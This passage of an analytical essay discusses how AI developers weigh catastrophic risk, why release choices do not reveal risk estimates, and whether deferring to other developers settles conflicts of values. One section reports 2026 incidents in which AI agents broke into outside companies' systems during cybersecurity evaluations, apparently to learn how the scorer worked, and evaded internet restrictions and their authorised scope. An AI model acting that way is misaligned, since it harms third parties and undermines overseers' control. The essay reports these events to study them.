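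Bostrom replied to similar criticisms from other readers in an online discussion of the paper. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or claim to endorse it overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics and is worth studying separately, as philosophers often study single theories. He agreed that people have wishes about humanity's survival, but said these belonged in the analysis he had set aside. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. One critic answered that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

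Another critic pointed to a note in which Bostrom says that *p* can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Under the simplest model, it would then also be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though it would leave some survivors and a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave none. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, where the death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk.

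Bostrom answered that it would be misleading to describe 97% as an acceptable risk. The simplest model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and it omits fairness and much else. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. His models leave out this distinction, and the reply may not help a developer who expects its own launch to kill people.

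The surgery comparison also raises the question of who decides. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation risks only his own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström thinks a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In the online discussion, a different critic complained that Bostrom's comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can inform the choice no matter who ought to make it. He also thinks the real decision will probably not come from the most legitimate process.

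Under this analysis, people would also disagree about when to launch, even if they all cared only about living longer and agreed about the danger. Someone with ten years left to live would want to launch within months, while someone with sixty would want to wait more than a decade, so no single launch date would suit both.

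## Finding out which kind of disagreement is present

A release shows that the developer's estimate of the risk was below its risk threshold, but not whether the estimate was low or the threshold was high. People often guess at the answer. Building at full speed doesn't necessarily mean that a developer thinks the risk is low, since Cedar does so while putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Yet the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* concludes that AI companies think the risk is much lower than safety researchers do, partly because the companies are building at full speed.

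### Why choices don't reveal beliefs

Economists call this the identification problem, and the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze was writing about it by 1961. Someone's choices reveal her beliefs only if a payoff is worth the same to her whatever happens. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If it were worth twice as much, she would bet as though his chance were about 18%, and anyone who saw only her bets would mistake 18% for her belief.

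Expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, so raising the probability and lowering the utility to match leaves the product unchanged. As *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows, if one pair of beliefs and utilities fits a person's choices, infinitely many other pairs fit them equally well.

The same is true of a release. The condition for going ahead can be rearranged as

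[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*L* / *B*] < 1

Birch, with an estimate of 2% and a loss of 19, gets about 0.39. Another developer, Hazel, estimates the risk at 10%, counts a catastrophe as a loss of 3.5, and also gets about 0.39. Both release the system, and both would still release it if the benefits of success fell by half but would refuse if they fell by two-thirds. An observer who varied only the benefits could not tell that Birch is optimistic and Hazel is tolerant of risk.

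The standard theorem on this subject, by the American statistician Leonard Savage, derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni's explanation that it does so only by adopting a convention that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. Savage wrote to a colleague that this difficulty was serious but that he was "willing to live with it". Some theorists don't consider it a problem, because every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the choices also predicts the same future choices. Any such pair is enough to predict whether Birch will release its next system, but not to decide whether to send Birch more evidence or offer it a deal.

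Drèze found a way to separate a decision-maker's probabilities from their values when the decision-maker can influence which outcome occurs. Suppose a safety measure would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point but reduce the benefits of success by a tenth. Birch would adopt it and Hazel would not, because Birch has far more to lose in a catastrophe.

| | Birch | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
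| Estimate of *p* | 2% | 10% |
| *L* | 19 | 3.5 |
| Value of release without the measure | +0.60 | +0.55 |
| Value if the measure cuts *p* by one percentage point | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Value if the measure halves *p* | +0.70 | +0.68 |

As the last row shows, if both developers believe that the measure halves the risk, both adopt it and they look alike again. Spending on safety can therefore reveal a developer's values only to an observer who knows how much the developer thinks the measure reduces the risk. Drèze later wrote with Aldo Rustichini that choices can separate beliefs from utilities only when the person choosing can influence the outcome. Baccelli disputes this, arguing that, under certain assumptions, the choices of people who depart from expected utility theory can identify their beliefs even without such influence.

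### Asking for both numbers

An interviewer could ask a developer for its estimate of *p* and for the highest *p* it would accept. Researchers have often asked for estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which in October 2023 questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their median probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Three more specific questions about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, produced medians of 5% or 10%.

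None of these questions measures how much risk the respondent would accept. The closest is about which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of a particular rival should not have influenced the answers. But a researcher might prefer faster progress either because she thinks the danger is small or because she thinks the benefits justify a large danger. Grace and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their questions about how much concern various scenarios deserve, since respondents could find a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous.

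Values can also affect the estimate itself, because they influence what a person counts as a "catastrophe". One commenter on *Winning the power to lose* (Katja Grace, 2025), a LessWrong post by the survey's lead author, gave two very different answers about doom, depending on its definition. He thought advanced AI made a silent universe without intelligence less likely. He also thought it quite likely that humans would stop being the most intelligent species, but he didn't mind that. A question about "extremely bad" outcomes would miss his second answer. A question that names the event, as the three on extinction do, avoids this problem.

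Thresholds are harder to ask about than estimates. Few people have had reason to settle on one. A developer that admits to a high threshold also risks angering the public, so it may prefer to give a low estimate of the risk.

### Sharing evidence and seeing who moves

If Birch's estimate is low because it lacks evidence that Alder has, Birch should raise its estimate when Alder shares that evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with people in April and May 2023, as described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

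Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
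|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in the worried group's median had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. Yet by the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

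Both groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 88%. Their estimates were also fairly close for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among sceptics and 40% in the worried group. But they disagreed sharply about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

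Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to general assumptions about the world. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. These look like different priors rather than different values, and would explain why eight weeks of shared evidence changed so little.

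Some remarks suggest what the sceptics valued. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People with thresholds that low might support the same restrictions as the worried group, even though their risk estimates were about 200 times lower.

The study can't show how common value differences are, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants whose probabilities differed. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists a later article on the limits of this kind of exercise, by much of the same team, in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

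### Offering a bet

Bets are supposed to make people report their beliefs honestly, since a false report costs money, but they work badly for catastrophes. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win and thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so her bets would mislead anyone who used them to predict the election. Bets on human extinction work even worse, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

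The pessimist could instead receive money now and repay more later if everyone is still alive. But the amount she would agree to repay then depends on the interest rate she could get elsewhere. Suppose she repays the loan after ten years. If she thinks extinction by then is 10% likely and could otherwise borrow at 5% a year, she should be willing to repay up to about $181 for every $100 she receives. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and could otherwise borrow at 6% should be willing to repay up to about $183. A difference of one percentage point in the interest rate is enough to offset the difference between Alder's estimate and Birch's.

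Tsakas proposes a cleverer bet, which he illustrates with the paralysed husband. The wife learns that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. She then makes two bets on whether the doctor is a charlatan, one assuming her husband recovers and one assuming he doesn't. In either case she no longer cares whether the doctor is competent, so these bets do reveal her beliefs.

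Suppose she believes that her husband has a 10% chance of recovery if the doctor is a charlatan and a 30% chance if the doctor is an expert. She will bet as if the chance that the doctor is a charlatan is 25% if her husband recovers and about 56% if he doesn't. Only 10% and 30% produce that pair of probabilities, so an observer can infer them from her bets.

An interviewer could replace the doctor with a safety test that might be faulty and ask a developer to make the same pair of bets. This might work for a catastrophe that left people alive and money useful, but for extinction, one of the bets would be useless because it pays out only after everyone has died. Large companies might also bet for other reasons, since, as *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* points out, a bet can be a hedge against losses elsewhere. A developer might think regulators are unlikely to block its next system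 but still bet that they will, so that it gets compensation if they do.

### Asking what would make a developer stop

If a developer can describe a finding that would make it stop, it has shown that its decision depends on facts. Elm, which welcomes the replacement of humanity, couldn't describe such a finding about how likely replacement is. But a developer might also fail to describe one because it is so confident of safety that no realistic finding would change its mind.

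The answer doesn't distinguish Birch from Hazel either. Both would stop after a finding about 2.6 times as likely if the system would cause a catastrophe as if it wouldn't. They would differ only in their estimates of the risk, which the finding would raise to about 5% for Birch and about 22% for Hazel. An interviewer therefore has to ask for that estimate as well as the finding, which brings back the problems of asking for thresholds.

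Rosenberg and colleagues looked for findings of this kind, which they call cruxes. Participants considered about 250 candidate questions, most of which would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

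The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the worried participants were about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics, who put little trust in long theoretical arguments, wanted evidence of lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with a sceptic whose estimate would rise from 1% to about 3.4% after an alarming answer. The estimate more than triples, but a developer with Alder's 5% threshold would still go ahead.

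### Facts, values or money

*Winning the power to lose* argues that most people are on the same side of the AI debate, since everyone would benefit from surviving and having a great future. If so, those who want to speed up AI development and those who want to slow it down differ mainly in what they expect to happen. Adam Kaufman replied that people can understand the danger equally well and still choose differently. He wrote that some would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that shared human goals, while others would refuse even a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia.

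Another commenter, Knight Lee, thought that accelerationists tend to give low probabilities of catastrophe. In his view, those who accept that the risk is large often race to build superintelligence because they expect a worse future if another country builds it first, which he counted as another factual disagreement. Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, said that his own disagreements often come down to values, including one over how bad it would be to delay medical technologies that could have saved people's ageing parents.

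The exchange that followed shows how hard it can be to tell a disagreement about values from one about estimates. Logan Riggs said his values were similar to Barnett's but that he leaned the other way. He reasoned that about 1% of people die each year, so delaying advanced AI by a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. He put the total risk at about 10%, so for him the question was how much a delay would reduce it, which made the dispute look factual. It turned into a dispute about values after Michael Dickens pointed out that the calculation ignores people who haven't been born. Riggs agreed that counting them would change the answer drastically. Barnett replied that unborn people are merely potential, and that as far as he cares about distant generations, he doesn't favour humans over AI.

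Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure the mixture on a larger scale. They used several language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, into individual premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions conflicted. For each pair, they looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two arguments.

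| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Values account for only about a ninth of the root disagreements. Speakers often leave their values unstated, but Koçak and colleagues had the models reconstruct unstated premises too. They also note that the adversarial collaboration, where participants had months to bring out hidden values, suggested that values account for a small share of disagreement.

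But counting premises doesn't show how much each one matters. In one comparison, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so the method finds no value disagreement between them. Alder and Cedar could also both call extinction unacceptable and still disagree about whether to accept a 10% risk. The method would detect that difference only if the arguments it compares included how much risk each would accept.

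The mix of disagreements about causes and about values also varies with the subject. Koçak and colleagues compare OpenAI's Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of the four root disagreements between them concern causes, such as whether the gains will be widely shared. The other two concern values, such as whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action.

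Altman is one of the few people in this research who decides whether to release a leading AI system. The AI Impacts survey covers researchers who have published papers, the Forecasting Research Institute studied 22 forecasters and researchers, and most of the debate under Grace's post is between people who don't run AI companies. Altman's podcast remarks are also public statements by a chief executive. The evidence supports the view that people who argue about AI risk disagree mostly about what will happen, but it is much weaker evidence about the few executives and directors who make release decisions.

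Some forum writers hold that developers either think extinction is less likely than their critics do or put more weight on the benefits, and that this is an ordinary disagreement over facts and values. Others reply that money and rivalry can explain the same behaviour. A company whose models are a few months behind may have to sell at a loss while its competitors make large profits, so it has a strong reason to keep up, even if that adds a little to a risk its rivals are already creating. An executive might reason that a catastrophe would kill him whichever company caused it, but that he would gain a great deal if his own company won.

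Defenders of fast development answer that the people who build AI would die in a catastrophe too, so they have a personal reason to be careful. That is true, but a developer who counts only his own life treats everyone's death as no worse than his own. The defenders also propose checking whether developers lobby for limits on everybody, as they would if they wanted to slow down and only competition prevented it. One writer had known of no such lobbying, but in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for a slower pace. That supports the view that competition prevents them from slowing down, though a company gives up much less by calling for limits than by accepting them.

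### The summer of 2026 as a partial test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported the following month, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

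Every developer could read about these events, but they responded differently. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as posing a critical cybersecurity risk. Later that month, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

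Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download, on 10 August (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). But it delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*).

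Ranking the companies by caution from this record wouldn't measure their values. They didn't all have the same evidence, because OpenAI could study its own agents closely while its competitors read reports. They were deciding about different systems, and a developer with a weaker model could reasonably think that the attack was little evidence about its own model. A company whose agents have just attacked another business also has legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever it thinks about the risk of catastrophe.

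Even if developers had identical evidence about identical systems, their responses wouldn't show whether they shared the same values, because those responses would also depend on their initial estimates. Suppose all developers agreed that the July attack was five times as likely if their systems would cause a catastrophe as if they wouldn't. Birch and Hazel would both stop, despite their different values. A developer with Birch's values and an initial estimate of 0.5% would carry on, because its estimate would rise only to about 2.5%.

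Comparing one company's decisions over time is more informative. OpenAI paused, released a model and paused again within about two months. Its values probably didn't change twice that quickly, so the reversals more likely came from changes in its risk estimates, its safeguards or the pressure it was under.

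## Why deferring to others' judgment does not settle a conflict of values

Suppose Alder and Cedar have compared notes for months and agree on the facts, including a 10% chance of catastrophe. Alder still thinks release is wrong and Cedar still thinks it is right. Each respects the other's intelligence and honesty. In the original model of the unilateralist's curse, that respect would give each a reason to move toward the other's view. There is a short argument that it gives no such reason here:

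1. One developer's verdict is evidence that another is wrong only if both are answering the same question.
2. Developers with different values who ask whether a release is worth doing are answering different questions, because each means worth doing by its own values.

If both premises are true, Cedar's verdict gives Alder no reason to change its own. The factual estimate behind the verdict still might.

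Suppose the two companies hadn't yet compared estimates, and Cedar refused to release. Cedar accepts risks of up to 20%, so it must think the risk is higher than that. Alder, with a limit of 5%, should treat the refusal as a strong warning. Cedar would learn much less from a refusal by Alder, since Alder refuses at 10% and Cedar doesn't. A developer therefore learns most from a refusal by a company that tolerates more risk than it does, or an approval by one that tolerates less. Once both companies have shared their estimates and evidence, their verdicts add no further information about the risk.

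### Aumann's theorem

The best-known result on disagreement between rational people seems to favour deference. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

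Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same prior, that every bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, they may still disagree after one exchange, but they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised numbers.

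The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between the two people. One person's private information divides this into separate cases, and she assigns the event the same probability in each, since otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. That probability is therefore also the average over all the cases, which is the probability of the event given only the common knowledge. The same is true of the other person's probability. Since they share the same prior, the two probabilities are equal.

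The proof does not depend on what either person wants. Alder and Cedar both put the risk at 10%, so they already agree as the theorem requires. Applying the theorem to the claim that release is worth doing would require specifying whose values to judge it by. Alder and Cedar would then agree that release is bad by Alder's values and good by Cedar's.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the theorem as a possible escape from the curse, since if all actors reach the same estimate of a step's value, none will act just because their estimate is the highest. They doubt that it helps much in practice, because people have different priors and can't easily make their honest estimates common knowledge. Differing values add another obstacle, because the step then has no single value for everyone to estimate.

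### If there are moral facts

The second premise looks weaker if moral realism is true. Alder and Cedar might then both be asking how bad a catastrophe really is compared with success. Alder's answer is 19 and Cedar's is 4, so at least one of them has made a mistake. (This doesn't apply to a company that wants to release only for the profit.)

Cosker-Rowland (2017) observes that deep moral disagreement is particularly troubling when the other side is about as capable as we are and seems just as well informed about the non-moral facts, as is the case with Alder and Cedar. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that we should give the conclusions of such an "epistemic peer" the same weight as our own. Under his rule, Alder should ask what chance it would have given itself of being right in such a dispute before it considered the question or heard Cedar's answer. If that chance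 is 50%, Alder should now be only 50% confident that it is right.

This seems to require suspending judgment on nearly every important question, but Elga denies that it does. People on opposite sides of a moral question such as abortion usually disagree about many related questions. Each has already concluded that the other is often wrong about these questions, and so doesn't count the other as a peer. Elga's reply avoids the unwelcome result, but it also lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them about enough things.

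Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and we have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that we are. We can compare weather forecasters by checking their forecasts against the weather, but anyone who scored people's moral verdicts would have to rely on their own moral views. If she is right, many beliefs about controversial moral questions aren't knowledge. King (2011) replies in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that her key premise lacks adequate support and is probably false.

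Even if McGrath is right, her argument gives Alder a reason to be less confident in 19 rather than a reason to adopt 4. Without an independent way to check moral verdicts, Alder can't establish either that Cedar is as reliable as Alder or that Cedar is less reliable.

McGrath also asks why relying on moral experts seems so odd. Most people take a doctor's word about medicine, but would hesitate to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because an expert said so. This is a puzzle for realists, because if there are moral facts, one would expect some people to be experts on them. The realist philosopher David Enoch has argued that a person should sometimes defer to a better moral judge because doing so lowers the risk of acting wrongly. But he rejects the view that a person should give a peer's judgment the same weight as her own. He thinks nobody can treat her own judgment as just one opinion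 among many, and that a person with good reasons for a belief may take a peer's denial as a sign that the peer has made a mistake.

If Alder and Cedar accept equal weight, they still have to turn it into a decision. A common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to average an action's value across moral views, weighting each view by its probability. Averaging 19 and 4 makes a catastrophe a loss of 11.5. The threshold is then 1/12.5, or 8%, so both companies would refuse at a 10% risk.

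But this calculation counts success as 1 for both companies. They could just as well have counted a catastrophe as a loss of 1 for both. Success would then be worth 1/19 to Alder and 1/4 to Cedar, which averages about 0.15. The threshold would be about 13%, and both companies would now release. The choice of scale changes only the averaged threshold, since Alder's own threshold is 5% on either scale and Cedar's is 20%. Even if one scale is correct, as a realist may believe, Alder and Cedar would have to find it before they could know what deference requires.

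### What a successionist and a critic would have to concede

If Elm and Alder gave equal weight to Elm's gain of 0.5 from the replacement of humanity and Alder's loss of 19, both would have a threshold of about 9.8%, the same threshold Elm had when it was unsure whether the AI would be conscious. Elm would then refuse to release at a 10% risk, when before it would have released at any risk. Alder would have to accept an 8% risk, which is above its old limit of 5%.

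Elm gives up more in this example only because Alder's number is larger. Faggella's hopes for a worthy successor suggest a much larger number than 0.5. If a successionist counted replacement as a gain of 100, equal weight would oblige Alder to welcome being replaced. Even if Alder gave the successionist only a 16% chance of being right, the expected loss would disappear. So this kind of deference favours whoever claims that the most is at stake, even if the claim has little support.

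Successionists and their critics could each cite Elga's grounds for not deferring to the other. They disagree about whether preferring humans is a prejudice, whether value can exist without anyone to whom it matters, and often about whether the universe has a point of view, so each can deny that the other is a peer. Deference might still be appropriate between two critics who differ only over whether a catastrophe is 15 or 19 times as bad as success would be good, but they need it much less.

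Another party's verdict can also be a reason to reconsider one's own view without moving toward theirs. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model people who are unsure about their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Neither adopts the other's values, but both get a clearer idea of what they want.

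London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. Suppose a company values releasing a system at +0.5 but has never distinguished between publishing it and offering it through a service the company can monitor. The company thinks reflection would show that one of these is worth +1.5 and the other −0.5, but it doesn't yet know which. If release is equally likely to take either form, its expected value is still +0.5. Reflection lets the company choose the better form, which raises the value from +0.5 to +1.5.

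London and Mohseni also assume that a rational agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation she expects to have after reflection. If Alder expected that thinking about Cedar's view would lower its figure of 19, Alder should already have lowered it. Alder can therefore have a good reason to reflect without having reason to expect to end up closer to Cedar, whereas deference always moves one's judgment toward the other party's.

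### When differing goals make reports less reliable

So far Alder and Cedar have believed each other about the facts. This is easy when people want the same thing. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017) gives the example of a bomb disposal squad, whose members have no reason to mislead one another. But a developer that wants a different decision from the others may have a reason to slant its account of the risk, and the others will know this.

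Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a system's safety is a number *s* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer knows *s*, but a listener, such as a regulator or another company whose cooperation the developer needs, does not. The listener decides how widely to release the system, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener would like the release to match *s*, while the developer would like it to match *s* + *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what it wanted. Economists call *b* the developer's bias, but it can come from sincere values, such as Cedar's greater tolerance of risk. The developer can report any value of *s* without penalty, and the listener can't check the report.

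Exact, honest reporting can't last when the developer has a bias. If the listener believed any number it was given, a developer with a system at 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then report 0.7.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether *s* is below or above some cutoff *c*. A listener who hears "below" will choose the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and one who hears "above" will choose (1 + *c*)/2. For the developer to report truthfully on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two reports when *s* is exactly *c*. What it wants at that point, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the listener's two choices:

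*c* + *b* = 1/4 + *c*/2

This gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The listener chooses 0.15 after hearing "below 0.3" and 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3". A developer whose system is at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. No division into three or more ranges works at this bias, so the developer can't credibly convey anything more precise. The cutoff falls to zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or any larger one the developer can't convey anything.

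| Bias *b* | Most ranges the developer can credibly distinguish | Cutoffs | Share of the listener's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

(The last column measures uncertainty by variance and assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative arrangement. There is always another in which the listener ignores everything the developer says.)

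In this version of the model, both the developer and the listener prefer more informative communication, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Cheap Talk*. With a bias of 0.1, the developer's average loss is about 0.041. That loss would fall to 0.01 if the developer could bind itself to report the exact truth, even though the listener would never choose quite what the developer wanted. A developer may therefore gain from letting others check its claims.

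The direction of the difference matters when the decision is simply yes or no. Suppose only Cedar knows the risk, every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, and Alder has the final say. Cedar will recommend release whenever the risk is below 20%. Alder can then infer only that the risk averages 10%, so it will refuse despite the recommendation. If Alder is the informed party, it will recommend release only when the risk is below 5%, and Cedar can safely follow that advice. Cedar should also accept Alder's advice to refuse, because the risk then averages 52.5%. But it would miss the cases between 5% and 20% in which it would have preferred to go ahead. (If the risk could be no higher than 30%, Cedar would ignore a warning from Alder, because the average risk after one would be only 17.5%.)

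### Developers' own reports and outside evaluators

Much of what outsiders know about AI systems comes from model cards, in which developers describe how a system performs and what its limits are. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which a company creates an appearance of safety by reporting measures that do little to improve it. Its proposed remedies include independent audits, checks by the platforms that host models, and tests run by the wider community.

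These reports differ from the talk in Crawford and Sobel's model because outsiders can check some of them, and a false statement can damage a company's reputation. If a developer can prove that its system passed a test, a listener may reasonably take silence about that test as a bad sign. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers may not want to disclose the results of attempts to break their safeguards if those results suggest the safeguards are inadequate. But a developer may also stay silent for innocent reasons, such as fear of helping an attacker, so silence doesn't always mean the results were bad.

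The same work suggests building on an arrangement between Anthropic and METR. For its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR and answered its written and spoken questions. Documents that predate the review are useful because their writers were less likely to have an outside evaluator in mind. But even with confidentiality, a developer may worry that an outsider will find its practices alarming.

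An evaluator can be biased too. It may lean toward approval if it depends on developers for contracts, or toward restriction if its staff are more averse to risk than the public. Wolitzky describes an idealised case in which a listener can get the truth from two biased experts. If both experts know the truth, and there is some decision that both would hate, the listener can threaten to make that decision whenever their reports differ. Wolitzky doesn't claim that such a decision is always available. Real evaluators also make mistakes, so this rule would sometimes punish honest disagreement. It could also fail if a developer and its evaluator agreed on a story in advance.

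Developers may be more believable when they compare their own systems. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller profits equally from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that would gain equally from releasing either of two systems can credibly say which is safer. It has much more reason to distort its answer when asked whether the safer one is safe enough.

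### Beliefs shaped by interests

A developer can also mislead others without meaning to, because its interests have influenced what it believes. Aumann raises this possibility at the end of his paper, where he notes that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree about probabilities, and suggests that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Kulveit's explanation of successionism describes a similar process.

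Audits for dishonesty won't catch this bias, because the developer reports what it really believes. Pooling estimates also helps less. In the earlier example, five companies that shared a goal and averaged their estimates, which had independent errors, released a system worth −1 only 1.3% of the time. Suppose the prospect of profit raises every company's estimate by half a point. Averaging doesn't remove that half point, so the chance of release rises to about 13%. This is still far below the 84% chance that at least one company would release if each acted on its own estimate. If profit raises every estimate by a full point, the average is as likely as not to favour release, however many companies take part.

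Elga's rule is useful here because people applying it judge their own reliability before they consider the disputed question. Suppose a company with billions of dollars at stake knows it may disagree about a risk with an equally expert outsider who has nothing to gain either way. If the company expected beforehand that the outsider would be right more often in such disputes, it should give the outsider's estimate more weight than its own. Elga extends his view to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself, so the rule doesn't always give both estimates equal weight.

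Critics of AI companies also have interests, including careers and reputations built on warning about danger. Each side can accuse the other of believing what suits it, but the accusation alone doesn't show whose estimate is better. Forecasting records help with questions that will soon be resolved, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

### Complying without agreeing

Conforming only in action seems to avoid all these difficulties. Cedar could take part in a vote, lose, and hold back while still certain that release was right. Nobody would have to change a belief or a value, or trust anyone else's report. Bostrom and colleagues' advice to "comply in action, defy in thought" therefore seriously challenges the claim that a group decision can't settle a conflict of values.

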